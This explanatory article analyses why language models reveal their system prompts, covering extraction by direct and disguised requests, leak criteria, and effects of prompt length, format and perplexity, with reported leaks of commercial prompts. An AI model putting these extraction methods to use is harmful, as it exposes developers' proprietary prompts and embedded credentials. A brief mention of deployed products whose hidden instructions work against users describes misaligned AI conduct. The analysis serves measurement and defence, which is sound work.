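# Why Language Models Reveal Their System Prompts: Factors in the Prompt and in the Model

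## What prompt leakage is and how it is measured

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation with a large language model to set the model's task and rules. It may give the model a name and a tone, list subjects to avoid, describe the tools the model can call, or fix the format of its answers. Users usually do not see it. Prompt leakage occurs when the model's output reveals that text or information in it. This mostly happens because a user asks for the prompt, either openly (a direct request) or while hiding that aim (a disguised request).

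How often a model leaks its system prompt depends partly on the prompt's length and format, how familiar its wording is to the model, and whether it includes a secrecy instruction, which is a sentence telling the model not to reveal the prompt. It also depends on the model's size, its training and the settings it runs under. Studies of these factors do not all define a leak the same way, and the definition can change which of two models appears to leak more often.

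### How the prompt reaches the model

A language model takes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. An application therefore has to merge all its material into one sequence, which can include system instructions, earlier conversation, the user's message, retrieved documents and the output of tools (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*).

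The chat template is the format that joins the parts. In *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a very simple one: the system prompt after an instruction label, the user's message after a user label, and then an assistant label, after which the model writes its reply. Llama-2-chat, an open model from Meta, expects special tokens around the system prompt, while GPT-3 received the prompt and message run together, according to Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*.

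The model then generates its reply one token at a time. Writing P for the system prompt, I for the user's message and O for the reply, the probability of a whole reply is

Pr(O | P, I) = ∏ᵢ Pr(Oᵢ | P, I, O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁)

The system prompt P appears in every factor. The model needs it at each step to follow it, so the prompt's tokens are also available for copying at each step, and the formula does not distinguish following the prompt from reciting it. Any tendency not to recite has to come from training or from more text in the same sequence. Boundary tokens help a model distinguish the developer's words from the user's, but they do not prevent the model from copying the prompt. Zhang and colleagues recovered at least 90 percent of the tokens for 86 percent of their test prompts from GPT-4 and for 95 percent from the largest Llama-2-chat, both of which have such boundaries.

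A model may also receive hidden text that the developer did not write. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's programming interface and got the right answer, although he had supplied no date. The model still answered correctly when he added his own system prompt. He inferred that OpenAI places its own prompt above the developer's.

Two quantities from this machinery recur in explanations of leakage. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N it is

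PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4; if the probability is one fiftieth, it is 50. Low perplexity means the text is familiar to the model. Liang and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which would give the average probability, a number that can't exceed 1. But the values they report, such as an average of 37.67 for prompts on Llama-2, fit the standard definition.

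Attention is the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens while it computes the next one. At the current position the model forms a vector q, the query, and for each token j available to it a vector kⱼ, the key. The weight on token j is

aⱼ = softmax(q·kⱼ/√d) = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The weights sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. The exponential also widens gaps: with two tokens whose scaled scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and raising the higher score to 4 moves them to 0.98 and 0.02. An attention head is one component that performs this calculation with its own learned way of forming queries and keys. A model with about seven billion parameters has roughly a thousand heads, spread over its layers.

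### What a leak can cost

Many companies build a product by writing a system prompt for somebody else's model, and the prompt is most of what they own. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who has the prompt can essentially replicate the product. People also buy and sell prompts in marketplaces.

Some prompts also contain information that gives access to other systems. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 deployed applications and found access secrets in 1.6 percent of the leaked prompts and developers' personal details, including home addresses, in 2.9 percent. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key to its mapping service, so anyone who obtained the prompt could use that service at the developer's expense. About 5 percent of the leaked prompts revealed how the application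 called its tools, which is useful to someone planning a further attack.

OWASP, a security non-profit, says in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of its list of risks for software developers, that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret". Suppose a bank's chatbot has the daily transaction limit in its prompt, and a customer who learns the limit gets around it. In OWASP's view, the mistake was letting a language model enforce the limit, which is a job for ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. OWASP also says that credentials belong in systems the model cannot read, and that patient users can work out many of a prompt's rules from the model's responses without seeing the prompt's wording.

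OWASP (2026) widened the category in the next edition of the list, published in August. The category is now called "hidden context exposure" and covers any text given to the model but not meant for users, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP, says developers should assume that outsiders can discover such text.

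This advice works well for passwords and access rules, because a developer can move them out of the prompt. It helps much less when a company's product is the wording of the prompt, because the model needs that wording to work. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the prompts behind 88 commercial products. They accept that developers have partly legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as proprietary design and protection against attack. But they want independent auditors to read the prompts, because about 40 percent of the products had at least one instruction that worked against the user.

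A few developers publish their prompts. Anthropic began doing so for its Claude chat products in August 2024 (Willison, 2024), but only in part. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and states that other chats use unpublished versions. xAI posts prompts for its Grok models on GitHub, but in July 2025 it blamed a run of antisemitic output on prompt text that Willison found was missing from the published history.

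### Four criteria for a leak

Liang and colleagues define leakage in four ways, including exact leakage and fragment leakage. Exact leakage means the output contains the whole prompt word for word, with or without other text around it. Fragment leakage requires only n consecutive tokens from the prompt, and they use n = 3, 6, 9 and 12.

Fuzzy leakage depends on a similarity score between the recovered text a and the prompt b:

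L(a, b) = 1 − d(a, b) / min(Nₐ, N_b)

Here Nₐ and N_b are the lengths of the two texts, and d is the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn the shorter text into the best-matching stretch of the longer one. A leak has occurred if L reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9.

Functional leakage, also called soft extraction, is measured by comparing how the original and recovered prompts perform, regardless of their wording. The same model answers a set of test questions with each prompt, and a leak is counted if the average scores differ by no more than a tolerance δ.

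For each criterion, the leak rate is the share of tested prompts that meet it. Liang and colleagues call this the uncovered rate. All four criteria apply only to text that appears in the output, so they don't count cases where a model reveals a protected word by consistently avoiding it.

The criteria can give very different results, as an invented example shows. The system prompt has 16 words, each counted as one token: "You are a cooking assistant. Always answer in French. Suggest three dishes and never include nuts." When asked for its prompt, one model returns a copy missing only the word "never": "You are a cooking assistant. Always answer in French. Suggest three dishes and include nuts." Another returns a paraphrase: "I recommend recipes. Replies go out in French, with three meals, all free of nuts."

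Both outputs have 15 words. The faulty copy needs one insertion to match the prompt, so its similarity is 1 − 1/15, or 0.93. The paraphrase needs at least 13 edits to match any stretch of the prompt, so its similarity is 1 − 13/15, or 0.13. For the functional test, suppose an acceptable answer is in French, with three dishes and no nuts. Suppose also that on 100 test questions the original prompt produces 96 acceptable answers, the paraphrase 95 and the faulty copy 8. The tolerance is 0.05.

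| Criterion | Copy with "never" missing | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | No | No |
| Fragment, 12 tokens | Yes (13 in a row) | No |
| Fuzzy, threshold 0.9 | Yes (0.93) | No (0.13) |
| Functional, δ = 0.05 | No (difference 0.88) | Yes (difference 0.01) |

If each model always behaved this way, the copying model would have a leak rate of 100 percent when measured by fragments and zero when measured by function, and the paraphrasing model would have the opposite results. Which model is safer depends on what the developer wanted to protect. A thief can use a password from the prompt only if the model reveals it exactly, but a paraphrase would be enough for a competitor who wants to copy the cooking assistant.

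Such reversals occur in real data. Zhang and colleagues use two criteria for a leak. The exact criterion requires every sentence of the prompt to appear somewhere in the recovered text. The approximate criterion requires the longest common subsequence (the longest series of tokens found in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed) to cover at least 90 percent of the prompt. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, leaked more prompts than Llama-2-chat-7B by the exact criterion (48.7 percent against 44.6 percent) but far fewer by the approximate one (67.9 percent against 87.0 percent).

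Functional leakage can also be a misleading measure when the task is common. Almost any sensible instruction for judging whether a film review is positive produces good results, so a model could pass the test by guessing the task, without disclosing any of the developer's text.

### The experiments of Liang and colleagues

The most detailed comparison of these factors comes from Liang and colleagues. They assembled 961 prompts of four kinds:

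- 243 instructions for standard language tasks, such as classifying sentiment or deciding whether two sentences mean the same
- 233 prompts that had already leaked from GPTs, the customised assistants that outside developers build on OpenAI's platform
- 332 function descriptions in JSON, a structured data format, which tell a model how to call an outside service and contain hard-to-memorise strings such as web addresses and keys
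- 153 popular role-play prompts, typically longer and more detailed than the leaked GPTs prompts

They used both direct and disguised requests, and had GPT-4 rephrase each one several times so that the results would not depend on one wording. The simulated attacker saw only the model's replies and did not know the chat template. The open models were versions of Llama-2, Phi, Qwen, Vicuna and Mistral with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and the commercial ones were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To isolate the effect of size, they added Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They ran every test five times at default sampling settings and reported means and standard deviations. Most of these models date from 2023, so the comparisons between prompts and the measurements inside the open models are now more useful than the absolute rates,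 which are a poor guide to current products.

The choice of criterion also changes which model appears to leak more. When requests were disguised, Llama-2-7B-chat leaked a 12-token fragment from 48 percent of prompts, while the March 2023 version of GPT-4 did so for only 7 percent. Measured by fuzzy similarity at a threshold of 100 percent, the leak rates were 37 percent for Llama-2 and 65 percent for GPT-4. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's tendency to rephrase.

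That explanation cannot be complete, because a rephrased prompt should not score 100 percent. In response to direct requests, the same GPT-4 version reached that score for 79 percent of prompts but reproduced a 12-token fragment from only 3 percent of them. Part of the gap may come from the similarity formula, which divides by the length of the shorter text. An output consisting only of "You are a cooking assistant" would score a perfect 1 against the invented prompt above, although it contains only 5 of the 16 words, so a fuzzy score of 100 percent in Liang and colleagues' results does not prove verbatim copying. Zhang and colleagues divide by the length of the prompt, which would give the same output a score of 0.31.

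They also tested whether inexact copies work. They collected recovered prompts with a similarity below 90 percent from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and ran them on four of the standard language tasks. With GPT-3.5, F1, which combines precision and recall, fell by about 5 points on one task and 1 point on another, and on some measures the recovered prompts did better than the originals. Precision or recall differed by more than 30 percent between some prompts, so some copies worked much worse or much better than the originals even where the averages were close.

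### Checking a leak from a deployed product

Liang and colleagues chose their own prompts, so they could compare every output with the original. Outsiders who study a commercial product usually can't do this because they don't have the original prompt. A model asked for its instructions can produce a plausible set that no developer wrote, so fluent wording doesn't indicate whether the output is genuine.

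The usual way to check whether an extracted prompt is real is to repeat the extraction, because invented text should vary between attempts, unlike copied text. Willison judged that he had the real prompt for ChatGPT's study mode, a tutoring feature, because several approaches returned the same text. Yang and colleagues used a stricter procedure. They asked the developer for confirmation where they could. Otherwise, they sent the same request ten times, kept the case only if at least seven replies agreed in content, and had two researchers review the logs separately.

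Zhang and colleagues also varied the wording of the request. This is a harder test, since a model is less likely to repeat invented text when the request is worded differently. They also measured how reliably agreement between extractions shows that the text is real. They trained a classifier on 16,000 extractions from known prompts to estimate how much of the true prompt an extraction contained, based on the other extractions. When the classifier's confidence was at least 90 percent, it was right more than 90 percent of the time for most of the models they examined, and about 80 percent of the time for Alpaca-7B. They didn't have the original prompts for commercial products, so they compared extractions in several languages after translating them back into English.

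Agreement between the answers to repeated requests rules out random invention, but the model can still make the same error each time. Willison describes a user who obtained what looked like the system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive model at the time. The model could search the web, however, and may have found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4 there. If so, repeating the request would not have exposed the mistake.

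Published prompts are a better standard where they exist. Zhang and colleagues used a public version of Claude 3's prompt as a reference. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that a prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a semantic similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had released and reproduced specific details, such as the name of a subscription plan. The details are stronger evidence than the similarity score, because two unrelated system prompts would also resemble each other to some degree. *Just Ask* also reports that 91 percent of its extractions contain explicit statements of priority, as real prompts tend to. This is weak evidence that the extractions are accurate, because a model inventing a system prompt would probably include such statements too.

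Lin and colleagues took their 88 prompts from six public collections, whose maintainers reported repeating each extraction in separate sessions. To check the prompts, Lin and colleagues looked for the same product in the other collections and measured how much the texts overlapped. They found a match for 50 products; 22 of these overlapped by more than 70 percent and 8 were nearly identical. Low overlap does not necessarily mean that a prompt is fake. Their GPT-5 prompt overlapped by only 26 percent with its counterpart, which someone had extracted on a different date with different tools enabled. Nor does high overlap prove that a prompt is real, since one collection may have copied from another. The other 38 prompts appeared in only one collection, so the only evidence for them is the maintainers' own reports. Lin and colleagues also warn that such collections may over-represent products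 whose prompts are easy to extract.

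## Length and format of the prompt

The effect of a system prompt's length depends on how leakage is measured. As prompts get longer, complete recovery becomes rarer, but fragments leak more often because there is more text to leak. The share of the prompt that leaks hardly changes. Format may matter too. In one comparison, models reproduced structured function descriptions in full more often than prose instructions of similar length.

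### Leak rates at different lengths

Liang and colleagues grouped prompts into six length ranges, doubling from 16–32 tokens up to 512–1,024. They sampled six prompts from each range and recorded the lowest, highest and average leak rates on several models, including Llama-2-7B and the much smaller Phi-1.5B.

Leak rates measured by fuzzy similarity fell gradually as prompts got longer, and long prompts were clearly harder to recover at the strictest threshold, 100 percent. But fragment leakage rose steadily with length on Llama-2-7B, where the leak rate for 12-token fragments was close to 100 percent for prompts averaging 663 tokens.

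Part of the measured effect of length comes from the leak criteria. A 16-token prompt contains only 5 runs of 12 consecutive tokens, while a 663-token prompt contains 652, and reproducing any one of them counts as a leak. The similarity score also favours long prompts, because a short verbatim excerpt can score 100 percent. The rate of complete recovery probably falls faster with length than these scores indicate.

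The experiment also used only 36 prompts, and results within a length range varied widely, especially on the larger models. The short and long ranges probably contained different kinds of prompt, because many of the instructions for standard language tasks are a sentence or two long, while the role-play prompts are detailed.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no effect of length. Across three datasets and 11 models, the correlation between a prompt's length and the share of its tokens that leaked was r = −0.07. The correlation was statistically significant, but length accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in leakage (r² ≈ 0.005). Their prompts also covered a narrower range of lengths than those in Liang and colleagues' experiment. They dropped conversations longer than 256 tokens from one dataset, and the other two consist mostly of prompts a few sentences long, so most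 of the evidence comes from lengths below the top two ranges in that experiment.

### How copying errors add up

A simple model of copying shows why these results are compatible. Suppose a language model is reciting its system prompt and copies each token correctly with probability p, whatever happened to the other tokens. A prompt of N tokens comes out completely intact only if every token is right, which has probability

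Pr(whole prompt intact) = p × p × … × p = pᴺ

The expected number of correct tokens is Np, so the expected share of correct tokens is Np/N = p, which does not depend on length. A particular run of n tokens is intact with probability pⁿ, and the prompt contains N − n + 1 such runs, so the expected number of intact runs is

(N − n + 1) pⁿ

This number grows with N. For p = 0.999, or one error per thousand tokens on average, and runs of 12 tokens, the results are:

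| Prompt length N | Chance that the whole prompt is intact | Expected wrong tokens | Expected share correct | Expected intact 12-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.1 | 99.9% | 88 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1 | 99.9% | 977 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 10 | 99.9% | 9,870 |

About one in 22,000 attempts would recover a 10,000-token prompt perfectly, but a typical attempt would get all but ten tokens right. Liang and colleagues' strictest threshold comes closest to measuring the second column, and their fragment criterion depends on the last column. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of tokens recovered, which this model predicts to be the same at every length. We would therefore expect their measure to have a correlation near zero with prompt length, even if complete recovery fell sharply as prompts got longer.

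A long prompt therefore gives little protection to a password inside it. If the model copies each token correctly with probability 0.999, it copies a 20-token password correctly with probability 0.999²⁰, or 98 percent, whether the rest of the prompt has a hundred tokens or ten thousand. A longer prompt makes a perfect copy of the whole prompt less likely, but a competitor rarely needs one.

Small differences in p also matter much more for whole prompts than for fragments. At 512 tokens, a model with p = 0.999 would produce a perfect copy 60 percent of the time, and a model with p = 0.99 only 0.6 percent of the time. Both would almost always leak at least one 12-token run.

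### Where the independence assumption fails

The probability of copying a whole prompt is the product of each token's probability of being correct, given that all the earlier ones were correct. The formula pᴺ therefore does not require independence. It holds if p is the geometric mean of those probabilities and does not change with length. The figures for fragments and shares need the stronger assumption that one error has no effect on the next token, which real models violate in several ways.

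A model may refuse to recite the prompt, in which case it copies none of the tokens. Suppose it refuses half of all requests and otherwise copies each token correctly with probability p = 0.999. It would copy a 100-token prompt perfectly in about 45 percent of requests and a 1,000-token prompt in about 18 percent, but it would leak at least a fragment in about 50 percent of requests at both lengths.

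Even without a refusal, the whole recitation can fail if the model carries out the prompt instead of reciting it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 had a hidden instruction to read a text and work out who was speaking. When asked for the prompt, it replied that it needed a text to analyse, and only 22 percent of the prompt's tokens appeared in the reply.

Errors also tend to come in groups, because each new token depends on the output so far. A model that skips a sentence loses perhaps twenty tokens and may then resume copying perfectly. If one token in a thousand is wrong on average but errors come in groups of ten, a new group starts about once every 10,000 tokens. The model then copies a 1,000-token prompt without error about 90 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent if errors were independent. Estimating the rate of complete recovery from the average share of correct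 tokens, as if errors were independent, can therefore give too low a figure.

Finally, some tokens are harder to copy than others. A random key is harder to copy than a common phrase, for example, because the model can't easily predict the key's next character without looking back at the prompt.

Because of these complications, no single value of p fits Liang and colleagues' results. If p were 0.999, even very short prompts would leak a 12-token run almost every time, so the fragment rate could hardly rise with length. If p were 0.8, the rate would rise, from 23 percent of attempts for a 24-token prompt to nearly all attempts for a 663-token prompt. But the 24-token prompt would then leak in full only 0.5 percent of the time, whereas Llama-2 reached a similarity of 100 percent for 37 percent of prompts when requests were disguised. A mixture of near-perfect recitations, partial quotations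 and refusals fits better. The simple model also predicts that, if p is high, the share of replies reaching a similarity threshold such as 90 percent should hardly depend on prompt length. Liang and colleagues found that this share fell as prompts got longer, which suggests that replies to long prompts more often left out or reworded whole passages.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. At N = 1,000 and p = 0.999, ten independent attempts would produce at least one perfect copy with probability 1 − (1 − 0.368)¹⁰, or 99 percent. At N = 10,000, the probability falls to 0.05 percent, though the attacker could still compare the copies and correct errors that appear in only one of them. Zhang and colleagues used up to 105 requests per prompt and kept the most plausible result, which is one reason their leak rates were high. The calculation treats attempts as independent, but real ones are less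 so because a model can make the same omission every time.

### Comparing collections of short and long prompts

Zhang and colleagues also report results for each dataset separately, and the effect of length depends heavily on the model. One dataset contains brief task instructions and another more detailed role-play prompts. Llama-2-chat-7B leaked 84.0 percent of the brief instructions and 14.4 percent of the role-play prompts by the exact criterion. By the approximate criterion, which requires 90 percent of the tokens, the drop was much smaller, from 99.4 to 76.5 percent. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern. But Alpaca-7B leaked the detailed prompts more often than the brief ones by both criteria. GPT-4 leaked the two kinds about equally often by the exact criterion (68.0 against 70.0 percent) and the detailed ones more often by the approximate criterion.

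Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on two collections of short prompts and one of longer prompts. The short ones briefly assign the model a role, such as financial analyst or travel adviser, while the longer ones contain detailed guidelines. A leak meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the original and the reply, which is a measure of similar meaning and does not require the same wording. These were the leak rates, with no defence in place, for a request that gave the model step-by-step instructions:

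| Model | Short prompts, multilingual collection | Short prompts, ChatGPT roles | Longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B) | 99.0% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Falcon-3 (7B) | 92.9% | 85.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 85.2% | 83.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 86.0% | 96.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.5% | 29.5% | 80.0% |

In tests by Das and colleagues, short prompts were more vulnerable than longer ones on some models but not on others. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that short prompts are more vulnerable on every model and with every kind of request. The tests compared longer prompts with two collections of short ones, using three kinds of request. With all three, the longer prompts leaked least on Falcon-3 and GPT-4 but most on Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1. On Llama-3, they leaked least with two kinds of request and fell between the two short collections with the third. Leakage also differed a great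 deal between the short collections. GPT-4.1, for example, leaked 67.5 percent of one and 29.5 percent of the other, so something other than length must have had a large effect.

The conclusion is better supported for exact copies. On the three open models, Llama-3, Falcon-3 and Gemma-2, exact matches were more common for short prompts than for longer ones, while similarity scores stayed high for both. Gemma-2 leaked the meaning of longer prompts slightly more often than that of short ones, but their exact wording less often. Das and colleagues also limited every reply to 512 tokens, so a single reply could not reproduce a longer prompt in full.

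Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, extended the range to much longer prompts. They tried one existing extraction method on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest prompts described a persona in about 100 tokens. Later levels added output formats, tools and multi-step reasoning, reaching about 500 tokens, and the fourth level added defences against extraction. The last level used prompts from commercial products, which had 4,000 tokens or more. All five measures of similarity between the extracted and original prompts declined gradually from the simplest level to the most complex.

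It is hard to say how much of that decline comes from length, because the prompts also gained new components at each step. The fourth level, for example, added defences but only about 100 tokens. The results suggest that the extraction method worked less well on prompts like those in current products than on the short prompts used in most earlier tests.

Li and colleagues also show that format can distort measurements of leakage. Their example is an instruction to open a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that tells the model to refuse each step scores 84 out of 100 on a measure based on the longest common subsequence, because nearly all the words match the original. A version that keeps the meaning but puts it into tagged fields scores 27. If a model leaks a structured prompt as prose, or the reverse, a word-based score may miss most of the leak.

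### Prose instructions and function descriptions

To compare formats more directly, Liang and colleagues sampled prose instructions and JSON function descriptions of similar length, between 256 and 1,024 tokens. Short fragments leaked equally often from both, but the formats differed when the researchers required closer similarity to the original. At a threshold of 100 percent similarity, the leak rate was almost zero for most prose prompts, while some function descriptions still leaked, though less often as they got longer.

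Liang and colleagues found this surprising, because function descriptions contain web addresses and keys that should be harder to reproduce than ordinary sentences. They attribute it to the model's familiarity with the text. The calculation above shows that a slightly higher p is enough to make rates of complete recovery differ even when fragment rates are equal.

Two other explanations are possible. A model can easily summarise or reword a prose instruction, but a function description has few natural paraphrases, and changing a field name makes the description wrong. Prose prompts also usually tell the model to do something, so the model may start the task instead of repeating the prompt, as GPT-4 did when asked for the instruction about identifying a speaker. A web service description is mostly reference material, so it gives the model less to act on.

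The two groups of prompts also used different templates. Prose prompts followed a plain instruction label. For function descriptions, Liang and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model could use the function to help users, and put the description in quotation marks. The quotation marks showed where the description began and ended, and the added sentence identified it as separate from the instructions. Either could make the description easier to copy exactly. Separating the effect of JSON from that of the template would require testing both formats in both templates, or writing the same content once as prose and once as JSON.

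The experiment therefore shows that function descriptions can leak almost unchanged, but it is weak evidence that JSON itself causes more leakage. The result still matters because tool descriptions now make up a large part of many system prompts.

### Very long prompts from current products

Prompts extracted from commercial products in 2026 are far longer than those in most of these experiments. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) analysed 407 prompts from 62 companies, nearly all leaked or reconstructed by outsiders. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words, and those for tools that build apps averaged 7,153. By a rough automatic classification, about 58 percent of the words concerned tools and how to use them.

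For five Claude models, they could compare a leaked prompt with the one Anthropic had published. The published versions averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Patsakis and colleagues calculated how many of the five-word sequences in each published prompt also appeared word for word in the leaked file:

| Model | Published words | Leaked words | Published sequences found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
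| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

None of the five would count as a leak of the published text under the exact criterion, but all would under a fragment criterion. For four of the models, the overlap is strong evidence that the leaked file contains real material from Anthropic, although whoever made the file could also have copied the published prompt into it. The missing sequences may not be copying errors. When Zhang and colleagues compared an extracted Claude 3 prompt with a version published nine days earlier, the same three sentences were missing in every language they tried. They thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in between.

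The overlap is much weaker evidence about the additional text in the leaked files, which averages about 17,000 words per file and mostly describes tools. Anthropic has not published that text, so Patsakis and colleagues had nothing to compare it with. They also found that successive leaked Claude prompts differed by about 15,000 words per release, counting additions and removals, while successive published versions differed by about 1,300 to 1,400. They attribute the gap to instability in the leaked record and warn against reading that record as a history of the product.

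Later leaks were longer. In September 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he described as the full prompt of Claude Fable 5.1. The text had more than 275,000 characters and described 46 tools, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露*, 2026). Anthropic's published version had about 27,000 characters. In November, Pliny posted a file of 953,659 characters for Fable 5.2 (新智元, *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了*, 2026). Anthropic's published version for that model had 31,881 characters, or 3.3 percent as many.

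Anthropic has confirmed only the text it published. The Fable 5.2 report mentions no confirmation of the other 920,000 or so characters and no comparison with a second, independent extraction. The report also attributes the file to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If that is right, the published prompt may not correspond to the file, because Anthropic publishes prompts for its consumer chat apps but not for Claude Code (Willison, 2026).

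It is also unclear whether the whole file is a system prompt. About 330,000 of its characters describe 128 tools, and another 428,000 belong to 44 built-in manuals for tasks such as booking a table by phone. Patsakis and colleagues excluded Claude Code's bundled tool and skill documentation from their collection because they did not consider it part of the system prompt. Removing only the manuals would make the file 45 percent shorter.

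At roughly four characters per token, the file would have about 240,000 tokens. To have an even chance of reciting it perfectly in one attempt, a model could average no more than about one error per 350,000 tokens. Extracting the text in sections would be easier, because a person could repeat only the sections that looked wrong, but any mistake the model made every time would remain. These files show that outsiders can obtain very long texts that, in the cases anyone has checked, overlap heavily with real prompts. They cannot be used to calculate a leak rate, because nobody has counted the failed attempts and the complete originals are not public.

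## Whether familiar text leaks more easily

Liang and colleagues attribute the near-complete recovery of function descriptions to familiarity. They hypothesize that a model reproduces a prompt more readily when the text is more predictable to it, as measured by low perplexity, and they call this the "convincing premise". Their experiments give the hypothesis little support. Llama-2 leaked prompts more often after they were rephrased, whether the rephrasing lowered or raised perplexity, and GPT-3.5 leaked more fragments after the researchers scattered random tokens through its prompts. No study appears to have compared perplexity with leak rates on newer models.

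### Why predictability might matter

The idea resembles an earlier finding in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022), which compared many wordings of instructions for the same task. The wordings came from having GPT-3 paraphrase a few handwritten prompts and from translating prompts into another language and back. Wordings with lower perplexity gave better results over a wide range of tasks. But a model that follows familiar instructions more reliably might also be more likely to carry them out than to recite them, which would reduce leakage.

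Models reproduce text from their training data. *Many-Shot Regurgitation (MSR) Prompting* (2024) compared about 600 Wikipedia articles from well before the models' training cutoffs with about 600 recent ones, and the models produced word-for-word matches more often with the older articles. This could matter for a developer who takes a system prompt from a public collection, because the model may have memorised it. If the developer writes the prompt from scratch, the model has to copy it from the context.

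Predictability could help with that kind of copying too. Suppose that a model would give the correct next token probability b if it could not look back at the prompt, and that looking back multiplies the odds of that token by K. The probability of copying the token correctly is then

p = Kb / (Kb + 1 − b)

With K = 1,000, a 100-token text is copied without error 74 percent of the time if every token has b = 1/4 (perplexity 4), but only 0.8 percent if every token has b = 1/50 (perplexity 50). With K = 100,000, those figures rise to 99.7 and 95 percent. If copying works roughly like this, familiarity should matter a great deal for models that copy poorly but very little for those that copy well.

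### Perplexity and leak rates across prompts

Liang and colleagues first looked for the pattern in existing prompts, plotting leak rates against perplexity for 748 cases on Phi-1.5B and Llama-2-7B, using 11 disguised requests. If each case pairs one prompt with one request, the test covered 68 prompts.

Prompts with low perplexity tended to leak more, and the few with a perplexity above 50 leaked relatively little. But on Phi-1.5B, most prompts had low perplexity and still leaked little. The model rarely recited anything in response to disguised requests (in a separate test it reached 100 percent similarity for about 1 percent of prompts), so there was little leakage for perplexity to predict.

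The word "premise" suggests a weaker claim, that familiarity is necessary but not sufficient for leakage. The Phi results are compatible with that. Only unfamiliar prompts that leak often would contradict it, and the test included few unfamiliar prompts, since most had a perplexity below 60.

Liang and colleagues describe the correlation between familiarity and leakage as strong, but the two coefficients they report measure something else. These are Spearman correlations of 0.89 for Phi-1.5B and 0.92 for Llama-2-7B, between the perplexity of the original prompt and the perplexity of the text recovered from it. A Spearman correlation compares rankings. If there are n prompts and dᵢ is the difference between prompt i's ranks on the two measures, then, without ties,

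ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation is 1 if both measures put the prompts in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Suppose three prompts have perplexities of 10, 30 and 90, and the texts recovered from them have perplexities of 12, 27 and 95. The correlation between the two sets of perplexities is 1, even if the prompts' leak rates are 10, 50 and 90 percent, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

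We would expect a high value from any kind of copying, since an accurate copy has about the same perplexity as the original and even a poor copy often keeps the original's subject and style. Phi-1.5B reached 0.89 while leaking very little. Liang and colleagues conclude that the perplexity of an output can't be used to judge whether an extraction succeeded.

They also list eight prompts with their perplexities and leak rates at 70 percent similarity. The Spearman correlation between perplexity and leak rate is about −0.46, which is in the predicted direction but could easily be chance with eight selected examples. A role-play prompt about statistics had a perplexity of 38.63 and leaked for 45 percent of requests, a higher rate than five of the six prompts with lower perplexity.

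Two of the eight prompts contain the same instruction, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. With three worked examples, its perplexity was 9.03 and it leaked for 81 percent of requests. Without them, its perplexity was 14.00 and it leaked for 9 percent. Familiarity is a poor explanation for such a large difference. The examples made the prompt several times longer, and the similarity score is biased towards long prompts. The short version also ends with a colon, where the sentences to be judged would go, so the model may have started the task instead of reciting the instruction.

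### Rephrased prompts

To test whether perplexity affects leakage, Liang and colleagues rephrased the prompts to lower or raise their perplexity, or inserted random tokens, and measured leakage again. The table gives average leak rates for disguised requests, with perplexities for the Llama-2 test.

| Prompt | Perplexity | Llama-2, 3-token fragment | Llama-2, 70% similarity | Llama-2, 100% similarity | GPT-3.5, 3-token fragment | GPT-3.5, 70% similarity | GPT-3.5, 100% similarity |
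|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.67 | 75% | 68% | 37% | 41% | 48% | 31% |
| Rephrased, lower perplexity | 23.95 | 86% | 81% | 67% | 43% | 48% | 30% |
| Rephrased, higher perplexity | 52.04 | 87% | 81% | 59% | 49% | 53% | 34% |
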